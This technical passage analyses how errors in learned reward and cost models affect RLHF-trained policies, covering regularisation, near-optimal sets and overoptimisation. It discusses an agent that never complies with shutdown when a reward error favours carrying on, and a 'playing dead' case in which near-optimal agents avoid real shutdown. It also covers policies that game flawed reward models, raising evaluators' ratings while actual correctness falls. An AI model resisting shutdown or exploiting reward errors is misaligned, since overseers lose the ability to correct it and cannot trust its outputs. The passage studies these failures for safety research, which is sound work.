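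1. Let b be the budget, c_n the uniform error of the cost model, and π° a policy whose true expected cost is at most b − s. The number s > 0 is the slack.
2. Take any policy π that satisfies the true constraint. At the start of each episode, follow π° with probability t and π otherwise. The true expected cost of this mixture is at most b − ts.
3. The learned cost of any policy differs from its true cost by at most c_n/(1 − γ). The mixture therefore satisfies the learned constraint if t = c_n/(s(1 − γ)), provided that this is at most 1.
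4. As c_n tends to zero, so does t, and the occupancy measure of the mixture converges to that of π. The feasible set, described by occupancy measures, is therefore lower hemicontinuous.

If π is the best policy under the true constraint, the mixture loses at most a share t of the range of returns. The learned constraint therefore lowers the best achievable return by at most

c_n/(s(1 − γ)) · (max J_R − min J_R).

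In a one-step problem with a slack of 0.1, a cost error of 0.001 causes a loss of at most 1% of the range. If the reward is learned too, its error adds at most 2e_n/(1 − γ) to the loss. *Lipschitz Continuity of the Value Function in Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Problems* (2016) proves a similar result for control problems with linear dynamics and convex costs. Under a Slater-type condition, a small change in the constraints and costs changes the optimal value by at most a constant times the size of the change.

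The cost model can also underestimate costs, in which case a policy that satisfies the learned constraint can exceed the true budget by at most c_n/(1 − γ). A developer who can't accept any excess can lower the training budget by that amount. This uses up part of the slack and doubles t in the argument above.

Developers often enforce a constraint by multiplying the cost by a number, called a multiplier, and subtracting the result from the reward. The continuous-time paper proves strong duality under Slater's condition, so the right multipliers reproduce the constrained optimum value. In the example with a budget of 0, the multiplier must be at least n to cancel the reward of an action with learned cost 1/n, so it grows without limit as the cost model improves. With a budget of 0.01, a multiplier of 100 is always enough. A fixed multiplier avoids the discontinuity, because every policy remains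 feasible and only the objective changes, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy stays within the budget.

A cost model that outputs a probability of harm through a sigmoid function never outputs exactly zero. This is a problem if the budget is set to zero, as a designer might do when the cost stands for serious harm. If refusing to answer also gets a small positive score, no policy satisfies that budget, so there is no learned optimum.

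Comparisons between responses to a prompt determine their rewards or costs only up to an unknown constant. This constant is harmless in a reward, but not in a constrained cost. Adding 0.05 to the cost of every response has the same effect as cutting the budget by 0.05, which can make the constraint impossible to satisfy. Developers therefore need some absolute labels, such as judgements of whether a particular response is acceptable, to give a budget on the learned cost a definite meaning.

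## Can regularisation or near-optimal policies restore continuity?

When responses tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small error in the learned reward can switch the learned optimum from one to another. Developers can avoid this jump by adding a regularisation term that gives the training objective a single optimum, which changes gradually with the reward. Or they can keep every policy whose return is close to the best, instead of only the optimal policies. Either remedy sacrifices some return, and sacrificing more makes the result more stable.

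### A bonus for randomness

Entropy measures how random a choice is. In state s it equals

H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

which is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and log |A| if it takes all |A| actions equally often. Entropy regularisation adds α times the entropy to the reward at every step. The number α > 0 is the temperature.

In a one-step problem, a little algebra gives the optimum. Let p(a) = e^(R(a)/α)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(R(b)/α) over all actions b. Then R(a) = α log p(a) + α log Z, and so

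Σ π(a) R(a) + αH(π) = α log Z − α Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from p, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only if π = p. The regularised objective therefore has exactly one optimum, p, called the softmax policy. This policy gives equal probabilities to actions with equal rewards.

With many steps, the softmax formula uses soft action values in place of rewards. These values solve

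Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ α log Σ e^(Q(s′, a′)/α) ],

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. Xu proves that replacing R by R_n moves the softmax policy by a distance of at most

e_n / (2α(1 − γ)).

The proof has two steps.

1. The expression α log Σ e^(Q/α) behaves like a smoothed maximum, and it never changes by more than the largest change in the action values. The argument for ordinary action values therefore works here too, and soft action values move by at most e_n/(1 − γ).
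2. If the action values in a state move by at most D, the softmax policy there moves by at most D/(2α). With two actions, the probability of the first is σ(d/α), where d is the difference between their values. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4 and d changes by at most 2D, so the probability changes by at most D/(2α).

Suppose that two responses tie and the learned reward overrates one of them by 0.01.

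| Temperature α | Probability of the favoured response | Distance moved | Xu's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.49995 | 5 |

At α = 0.1 the error hardly changes the policy. At α = 0.001 the policy is almost a full maximiser, and the bound is useless because no distance exceeds 1. If the learned reward also underrated the other response by 0.01, the favoured one would have a probability of 0.550 at α = 0.1, and the distance would nearly reach the bound.

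Regularisation also limits the effect of imperfect training. By the identity above, a policy that falls short of the best regularised objective by δ has a KL divergence of δ/α from the softmax policy. By Pinsker's inequality, its distance from the softmax policy is then at most √(δ/(2α)). For example, if α = 0.1 and the shortfall is 0.001, the distance is at most about 0.07.

### What stability costs

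If the temperature stays fixed while the uniform error tends to zero, the learned policies converge to the softmax policy for R, which is usually not optimal for R. In the example with responses A, B and C, the softmax policy gives the wrong response C a probability of about 0.00002 at α = 0.1 and 0.155 at α = 1.

A general bound follows from the fact that the discounted sum of entropies lies between 0 and log |A|/(1 − γ). Let π* be truly optimal and let π_α be the softmax policy for R. The entropy bonus can't lower the return of π*, and π_α does at least as well as π* once both receive their bonuses. Hence

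J_R(π*) ≤ J_R(π_α) + α log |A|/(1 − γ),

so the regret of π_α is at most α log |A|/(1 − γ). For the same reason, the softmax policy for R_n has a learned return within α log |A|/(1 − γ) of the best. By the earlier bound for imperfect training, its true regret is at most (2e_n + α log |A|)/(1 − γ).

The logarithm can be large for language models. Suppose one correct response has a reward of 1 and 10,000 wrong ones have a reward of 0. At a temperature of α = 0.1, each wrong response is about 22,000 times less likely than the correct one, but together they have 31% of the probability. With 10^470 wrong responses, the temperature would have to be below about 0.0009 for the correct response to be more likely than all of them combined. At that temperature, Xu's bound guarantees nothing unless the uniform error is below about 0.002.

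Xu calls this drawback a "blurring" of behaviour. The policy becomes less deterministic and may give noticeable probability to subtly flawed text that the reward model scores almost as highly as the best text.

### When temperature and error shrink together

A developer could lower the temperature as the reward model improves. The regret bound then tends to zero, but the policy's behaviour at a tie depends on the ratio of the error to the temperature. In the running example, the learned scores of A and B differ by 1/n, with alternating sign. Once C's probability is negligible, the policy answers A with probability σ(±1/(nα_n)), where α_n is the n-th temperature.

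| Temperature α_n | Error divided by temperature | Probability of A for large n |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 1/√n | Tends to 0.5 |
| 1/n | 1 | Alternates between 0.27 and 0.73 |
| 1/n² | n | Alternates between nearly 0 and nearly 1 |

More generally, if e_n/α_n tends to zero, then by Xu's bound so does the distance between the softmax policies for R_n and R at temperature α_n. If α_n also tends to zero, both policies approach the truly optimal policy with the greatest discounted entropy. This is because the softmax policy for R scores at least as high as every truly optimal policy on the regularised objective but has no higher return, so its discounted entropy must be at least as great.

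The learned policies therefore converge, which full maximisation couldn't guarantee. In a one-step problem, they converge to choosing each of the best actions with equal probability. With more steps, the limiting policy more often chooses actions that leave more equally good options later. If going left leads to one optimal continuation and going right leads to three, the policy goes right about three times as often when γ is close to 1.

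This is consistent with the earlier result that no selection rule is continuous at a tie, because a selection rule must choose an optimal policy for R_n and the softmax policy is only close to optimal.

The typical error from N comparisons of two equally good responses is of order 1/√N, so the temperature α must shrink more slowly than 1/√N as N grows. With 100,000 comparisons, a typical error gives the response it favours a probability of 0.516 at α = 0.1 but 0.998 at α = 0.001.

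### Staying close to a reference model

Most RLHF systems use a different regulariser. According to Lambert, the most popular choice as of 2026 is still a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained policy and a reference policy, usually the model from which training starts. For one prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus λ KL(π‖π_ref), where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The same algebra as before gives its only optimum:

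π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/λ) / Z.

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Entropy regularisation is the special case in which the reference policy gives every response the same probability.

When two responses tie, the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference policy. If the reference policy answers A four times as often as B, the trained policy does too. An error of 0.01 in favour of A at λ = 0.1 raises A's share of these answers only from 80% to 81.6%. Xu calls the penalty a tie-breaker for this reason. In a one-step problem, the stability bound is e_n/(2λ), whatever the reference policy. If λ tends to zero but the error shrinks faster, the policies converge to the reference policy restricted to the truly best responses.

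The bound on regret no longer depends on the number of possible texts. Let p be the total probability that the reference policy gives to the best responses. Restricting the reference policy to those responses produces a KL divergence of log(1/p), and the penalised optimum scores at least as well as this restricted policy on the penalised objective. Its regret is therefore at most λ log(1/p). For p = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.46. If the best responses have a reward of 1 and all others 0, the actual regret is only 0.0045. But if the reference policy gives a particular response zero probability, the trained policy will too, however high that response's reward.

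Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate exactly what a flawed reward costs under this penalty. Let π_R be the penalised optimum for the true reward, and let N(y) = R_n(y) − R(y) be the error of the learned reward. Training on R_n multiplies the probabilities under π_R by e^(N(y)/λ) and rescales them to add up to 1. In an equivalent form of their result, the loss in expected true reward is

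−Cov( R, e^(N/λ) ) / E[ e^(N/λ) ],

with both the covariance and the expectation taken under π_R.

So an error lowers the true reward only if it tends to favour worse responses. Errors that only shift probability between A and B, for example, don't lower it. The weights e^(N/λ) grow exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss itself as growing this way, but the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward.

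Their next result shows that, for a fixed λ and bounded rewards, the loss is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the true reward times the root-mean-square error, both measured on the reference policy's responses. With a fixed KL penalty, it is therefore enough for the reward model to get closer to the true reward in this average sense, whereas full maximisation requires the uniform error to shrink.

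In the moving-error example, a full maximiser always chooses the wrong response n, which the n-th reward model scores at 2. If the data distribution is the reference policy and λ = 0.1, response n is e^10/2^n times as likely as the correct response. The regularised policy chooses n about 96% of the time at n = 10 but only 2% at n = 20.

However, the constant in the bound can be very large. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that it is at most e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest absolute reward. In the moving-error example, this is about 2 × 10^18, so the bound guarantees a loss below 0.01 only from n = 135 onwards, although the actual loss is below 0.01 from n = 22 onwards. A weaker penalty also delays the actual improvement. At λ = 0.01, response n remains more likely than the correct one up to n = 144.

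The same paper uses the bound to explain the benefit of averaging several reward models. If the models come from independent training runs and their errors average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches that of the penalised optimum for R at a rate of 1/√k for k models. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to the optimum for the biased average. Models built from the same starting model are likely to share mistakes, so adding more of them may not help much.

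All these guarantees concern the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which training may not reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and avoiding harmful answers. Three standard training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell substantially short of it at every divergence tested. Sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score came close, but needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the highest divergences.

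The penalty also doesn't correct errors in the learned reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" that limits how far the policy can move, and recommends improving the reward signal instead. It also notes that some recent large-scale training for reasoning, including training with rule-based rewards, works without a KL penalty. With a pass/fail reward, dropping the penalty removes a term that would break ties between correct solutions.

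### Errors with heavy tails

The softmax formula requires Z to be finite. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where Z is infinite. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

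Such a policy copies the reference most of the time but produces extreme scores slightly more often. Suppose the learned reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1. Scores above 10,000 then have a probability of 0.00000001 and average 20,000. Raising their probability to 0.001 adds about 20 to the expected learned reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.01. Raising the probability of scores above one million to just 0.00001 also adds about 20, but at a divergence of about 0.00015.

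If errors produce the extreme scores and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of these policies approaches that of the reference policy or something lower. The penalised objective then has no maximum for any value of λ, so there is no optimum that could vary continuously. This failure requires unbounded errors. If the true reward is bounded and the uniform error is finite, the learned reward is also bounded, so Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded reward prevents the failure, and that any reward on a finite set of texts is technically bounded. They worry that a reward model might still make errors large enough to have much the same effect.

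They also prove a positive result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This is because the weight e^(R_n/λ) is the product of a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error, and independence means the error's factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward. For example, if the true reward is standard normal under the reference policy and the error is also normally distributed, the expected true reward under the trained policy is 1/λ, however noisy the error is.

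Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as the tails. In an example adapted from theirs, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error therefore averages zero at every value of the true reward, but the highest scores still go to responses with a true reward between −1 and 1. As the penalty weakens, the expected true reward tends to 1 instead of growing without limit.

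Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the expected reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. They therefore found no sign of the catastrophic case in these models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and more recent reward models may behave differently.

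Even with heavy tails, training may not produce the policies that the theorem constructs. Many other families of policies also have a high penalised objective, and Kwa and colleagues think the learned reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together.

One remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare events more severely. Suppose the learned reward exceeds x with probability e^(−√x) under the reference policy, and a new policy raises that probability to 1/x. The KL divergence is then roughly 1/√x, which tends to zero as x grows. The Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the squared probability ratio averaged under the reference policy, grows roughly like √x. The paper proves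 that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence bounds the expected learned reward for a class of tails that includes this one but not power laws such as 1/x².

Clipping the learned reward is simpler, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce a new error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent that trades stocks for a clipped reward would have no incentive to account for the full size of the largest gains and losses.

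### Keeping every near-optimal policy

The second remedy leaves the objective alone. For a slack δ > 0, define the near-optimal set

Π_δ(R) = { π : J_R(π) > max J_R − δ }.

This set is lower hemicontinuous in the reward. Suppose π is in Π_δ(R) and the rewards R_n converge to R. The return of π and the maximum return are both continuous in the reward, so π's shortfall from the maximum under R_n tends to its shortfall under R, which is strictly less than δ. Therefore π itself belongs to Π_δ(R_n) for all large n, which proves lower hemicontinuity. Because the return is jointly continuous in the policy and the reward, the same holds for every policy close enough to π, so the graph of the near-optimal set is open.

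This step failed for exact optima, where the slack is zero. In the running example with δ = 0.1, the near-optimal set contains the policies "always A" and "always B", and all their mixtures, for every n ≥ 11.

Replacing > by ≥ makes the near-optimal set closed. If we describe policies by their occupancy measures, this set is both upper and lower hemicontinuous. Upper hemicontinuity follows from the closed graph, as in Berge's theorem. For lower hemicontinuity, the only new case is a policy whose shortfall is exactly δ, and mixing in a little of an optimal policy brings the shortfall below δ.

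The share of the optimal policy needed in that mixture gives a rate of convergence. When a policy is at the edge of the set, mixing in a share t of an optimal policy reduces its shortfall by at least tδ. Changing the reward raises the shortfall by at most 2e_n/(1 − γ), so t = 2e_n/(δ(1 − γ)) is enough to offset this. In a one-step problem, the near-optimal sets for R and R_n are therefore within a Hausdorff distance of 2e_n/δ, which is 0.2 when δ = 0.1 and the error is 0.01. More slack, like a higher temperature, gives more stability but allows worse policies. The two remedies also overlap, because the softmax policy belongs to the closed near-optimal set with slack α log |A|/(1 − γ).

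A developer who keeps the whole set of near-optimal policies still has to deploy one, but can choose it by a second criterion. In the earlier example, a system earns the same reward whether it complies with a shutdown instruction or carries on. If a small error in the learned reward favours carrying on by d, a policy that maximises the learned reward never complies. The developer could instead choose the policy that complies most often among those within 0.01 of the best learned return. Complying with probability q lowers the learned return by qd, so the chosen policy always complies if d is at most 0.01 and otherwise complies with probability 0.01/d, which is half the time at d = 0.02.

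Berge's theorem explains why compliance falls gradually here. The objective is now the probability of compliance, and the feasible set is the closed near-optimal set. Since this set varies continuously with the learned reward, so does the highest achievable probability of compliance. However, the developer needs a reliable way to measure compliance, because maximising a flawed measure would also favour policies whose compliance it overestimates.

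### A slack that shrinks

With a fixed slack, the near-optimal set always contains policies that are worse than optimal. Let N_n be the set of policies whose learned return is within δ_n of the best. If the slack δ_n tends to zero slowly enough that it is always at least 2e_n/(1 − γ), then N_n converges to the full set of true optima.

1. Every true optimum falls short of the best learned return by at most 2e_n/(1 − γ), so it belongs to N_n. The excess of Π*(R) over N_n is therefore exactly zero.
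2. Every policy in N_n has a true regret of at most δ_n + 2e_n/(1 − γ), which is at most 2δ_n and so tends to zero.
3. Take the policy in N_n that is farthest from Π*(R). Its regret tends to zero, and in a finite problem its distance from Π*(R) must then tend to zero too. The excess of N_n over Π*(R) is that distance.

Both excesses tend to zero, so the Hausdorff distance does too. This is the fourth claim about convergence, which exact learned optima don't satisfy at a tie.

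In the running example, the rule allows a slack of 2/n. N_n then contains every mixture of A and B, along with policies that answer C at most 2/n of the time. Its Hausdorff distance from the set of true optima is therefore at most 0.02 at n = 100. With a slack of only 1/(2n), N_n would exclude every policy that answers A more than half the time when n is odd, and the distance would never fall below 1/2.

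Econometricians use the same device when data can't single out one value of a parameter. Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer (2007), in *Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models*, study models in which a set of parameter values fits equally well. These are the minimisers of a criterion Q, but researchers observe only a sample version Q_n. In the 2006 working-paper version, they estimate the set by keeping every value at which Q_n is at most c/n, where n is the sample size. They prove that if c grows slowly, for example like log n, the estimate contains the whole true set with probability tending to 1 and converges to it in Hausdorff distance. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls this convergence Hausdorff consistency and traces its use in econometrics to work from 1995 and 2002.

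Chernozhukov and colleagues also show that too little slack can make the estimate fail to converge. Suppose the true set is the interval from 0 to 2, and the sample criterion is zero on the upper half but equals a random positive number divided by n on the lower half. If c is fixed, the random number exceeds it with the same positive probability at every sample size. When it does, the estimate omits the whole lower half and is at distance 1 from the true set. Letting c grow slowly with n prevents this.

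In the main applications, the slack can be as small as (log n)/n because the criterion squares the sampling errors. Learned returns depend linearly on reward errors, so with N comparisons the slack would be of order (log N)/√N, or about 0.04 for 100,000 comparisons.

Some problems need no growing slack. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the example of estimating average income from data that contain only a lower and an upper bound for each person. Every value between the average lower bound and the average upper bound fits the sample perfectly, so sampling error moves the ends of the interval but doesn't break the ties inside it. *Debiased Inference for Bounding Wage Inequality with Many Controls* (2026) uses this property to obtain the faster rate of 1/√N. It warns that the resulting set may be too small to serve as a confidence region, which must contain the true set with a prescribed probability.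 The equivalent for rewards would be an automatic check that gives every correct answer exactly the same score.

For reward models, the difficulty is again knowing e_n. If the developer underestimates it, the set may exclude some true optima. Overestimating it keeps the true optima but admits policies with more regret.

### Shutdown and near-optimal agents

A property that holds for every near-optimal policy is more robust than one that holds only for optimal policies. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) applies this idea to agents that can be shut down. It represents shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent can't leave. A decision process is (N, ε)-safe if every policy whose value is less than ε below the optimum from every starting state reaches a safe state within N steps on average.

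Suppose first that only the reward changes. A policy within ε/2 of the best under R_n is within ε/2 + 2e_n/(1 − γ) of the best under R. If e_n is at most ε(1 − γ)/4, every such policy is within ε of the best under R and reaches a safe state within N steps on average, as before. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this condition allows e_n to be as large as 0.0025.

Gunter and colleagues prove a more general theorem in which the environment may change as well as the reward. They measure the difference between two decision processes with a bisimulation metric, under which states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states with similar probabilities. If a process is (N, ε)-safe, every sufficiently close process is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that no unsafe state in the new process closely resembles a safe one.

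Their "playing dead" example shows why the theorem needs this last condition. They add an unsafe state that looks almost like shutdown, and every transition that led to the real shutdown state now leads to this one instead. In the new state, the agent can choose an action that brings it back into operation with a small probability at each step. If that probability is 0.001, the agent stays inactive for 1,000 steps on average before resuming. The new process can be arbitrarily close to the original, yet near-optimal agents never shut down.

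No policy can reach the real shutdown state in that example, because the change to the environment has cut it off. An error in the reward alone can't do this, since it leaves all transitions unchanged. The example therefore illustrates the risk of differences between the testing and deployment environments more than the risk of imperfect reward models.

Gunter and colleagues express their theorem in terms of the lower hemicontinuity of a different correspondence from Π*. It maps each decision process to the set of pairs (N, ε) for which the process is safe, and is restricted to processes whose safe states are clearly distinct from the others. Lower hemicontinuity means that this set can shrink only gradually as the process changes, which a safety guarantee requires.

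They prove a related result for a fixed policy, such as a language model after training. A small change to the environment can't suddenly lower the probability that the policy eventually shuts down, and they bound how fast this probability can fall. The bound is weak when shutdown takes a long time. For example, suppose there is one safe state and about a 1% chance per step of leaving the other states from which shutdown is possible. The bound then allows the probability of shutdown to fall by about 0.1 when the transition probabilities change by a total of only 0.00001.

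The theorem for near-optimal agents makes the demanding assumption that every near-optimal policy already shuts down. This assumption fails in the example where complying and carrying on earn the same reward, so designers would first have to make shutdown strictly better. The definition of safety is also narrow, because an agent may resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe if it shuts down soon enough on average. Gunter and colleagues point out that any process becomes safe in this sense if every step carries a 1/N chance of shutdown, whatever the agent does in the meantime.

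## Do better reward models give better policies in practice?

Most of the results so far describe policies that maximise a reward exactly. In practice, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model for a limited time, often for only a few passes over the prompts. The resulting policy depends on the starting model, the algorithm and the stopping point as well as on the reward. It can therefore be better than the worst case for a flawed reward model, or worse than the accuracy of a good one suggests.

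Suppose a starting model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 89.9% of the time and a rare wrong answer 0.1% of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model scores the three answers 1, 0 and 1.2. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as the KL penalty λ weakens, which has roughly the same effect as training for longer.

| Penalty λ | Correct answer | Ordinary wrong answer | Overrated wrong answer |
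|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 76.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 95.3% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 64.7% | 0.0% | 35.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% |

A policy that fully maximises the proxy reward would always give the overrated answer, but a policy from the middle of the range is right 95% of the time. This rise and fall of the true reward is called overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

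### A reward model in place of the truth

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true reward, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. The two methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

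The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the following formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures the initial benefit of optimisation, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so halving β with α unchanged doubles both. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Larger proxies therefore gave higher peaks and allowed more optimisation before the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in a new experiment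 with n up to 60,000.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

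One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses scored by a small proxy, the usual solution, "A sponge", had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

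The gold model's own errors are the main limitation of this design. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments omit any mismatch between the labels and what people want. That mismatch can matter a lot. In a 2024 experiment that Xu cites, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised human evaluators' ratings of a model's performance by 9.4 points, while its actual correctness fell by 1.8.

The decline in gold score suggests that the proxies' errors differ from those in the earlier example, where rewards and errors were normally distributed and independent errors could never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, which is a failure of coverage.

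They also tested the KL penalty. The penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### How much more data helps

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of data more closely. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 candidate responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any number of candidates.

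This peak rose roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A fit in log M accounted for 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. Growth was still slow when added noise changed about a third of the labels.

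Their theoretical explanation treats optimisation as picking the best of a set of random draws. Each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. If a policy may move at most a KL divergence of K from the starting model, its average gain is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first limit comes from how far the policy may move. The second exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. No policy can do better on average than the best of those relevant responses, and the maximum of N normal draws grows like σ√(2 log N).

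The bound suggests that developers should let K grow in proportion to log(pM). If K is smaller, they give up some of the possible gain, and if it is larger, they risk overoptimisation. This resembles the earlier advice to lower the temperature only as fast as the reward error allows.

Like the earlier bound on how much information a proxy needs, this one assumes independent rewards, but the real proxies transferred what they had learned to new prompts. The measured peaks are also somewhat optimistic, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best number of candidates, and developers have no gold model. The researchers also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training policies, so their results don't include any effects of training.

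### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments on small decision problems in grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones with up to 512 states. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They measured the drop as the highest true return at any level of optimisation minus the true return at full optimisation. Because the problems were small enough to solve, they could measure true return itself along the whole curve.

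The polytope of occupancy measures explains the shape of the curve. Optimisation starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true return rises at first. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face, which may lower the true return. Each further turn widens the angle between the path and the proxy, so this risk grows as optimisation continues.

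This picture leads to a stopping rule. Suppose a developer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, and the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward makes an angle φ + θ with the step, so the step can lower the true return only if φ + θ exceeds 90°. The developer should therefore stop when φ exceeds 90° − θ. At that point, the gain in proxy return per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. With θ = 10°, training may continue until the step is 80° away from the proxy, and with θ = 40°, only until it is 50° away.

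In the experiments, this rule always prevented the drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops training as soon as the return might fall under any reward function within angle θ of the proxy, even if the return under the true one would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues found smaller losses at small angles. As the reward model improves, θ shrinks and the rule allows more optimisation. For a given proxy in a finite problem, a small enough θ lets training continue to the proxy's optimum.

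The rule is hard to apply to a language model because it requires an upper bound on θ and estimates of the occupancy measure, which are noisy and take a lot of computation. If the assumed θ is too small, the policy may overoptimise as badly as it would without the rule.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) shows that accuracy alone doesn't predict how much a policy will improve in a limited amount of training. The spread of the scores also matters. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the current policy is likely to produce, the training signal is weak and the policy changes slowly.

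The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the learned reward over the starting model's responses. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. Even a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can have a small V, and so a long minimum time, because moving its scores closer together doesn't change their order.

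Their main experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and an existing reward model as the ground truth. They trained five proxies on data with different shares of the language model's own responses. They also made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true scores without changing the ranking. Before training, they put all the rewards on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
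|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one pass over the prompts. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on other responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Six reward models are very few for a correlation, and Razin and colleagues note that the negative signs partly reflect the inclusion of the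 compressed reward. They ran each setting three times, so the slow progress under that reward is unlikely to be the result of one unusual run.

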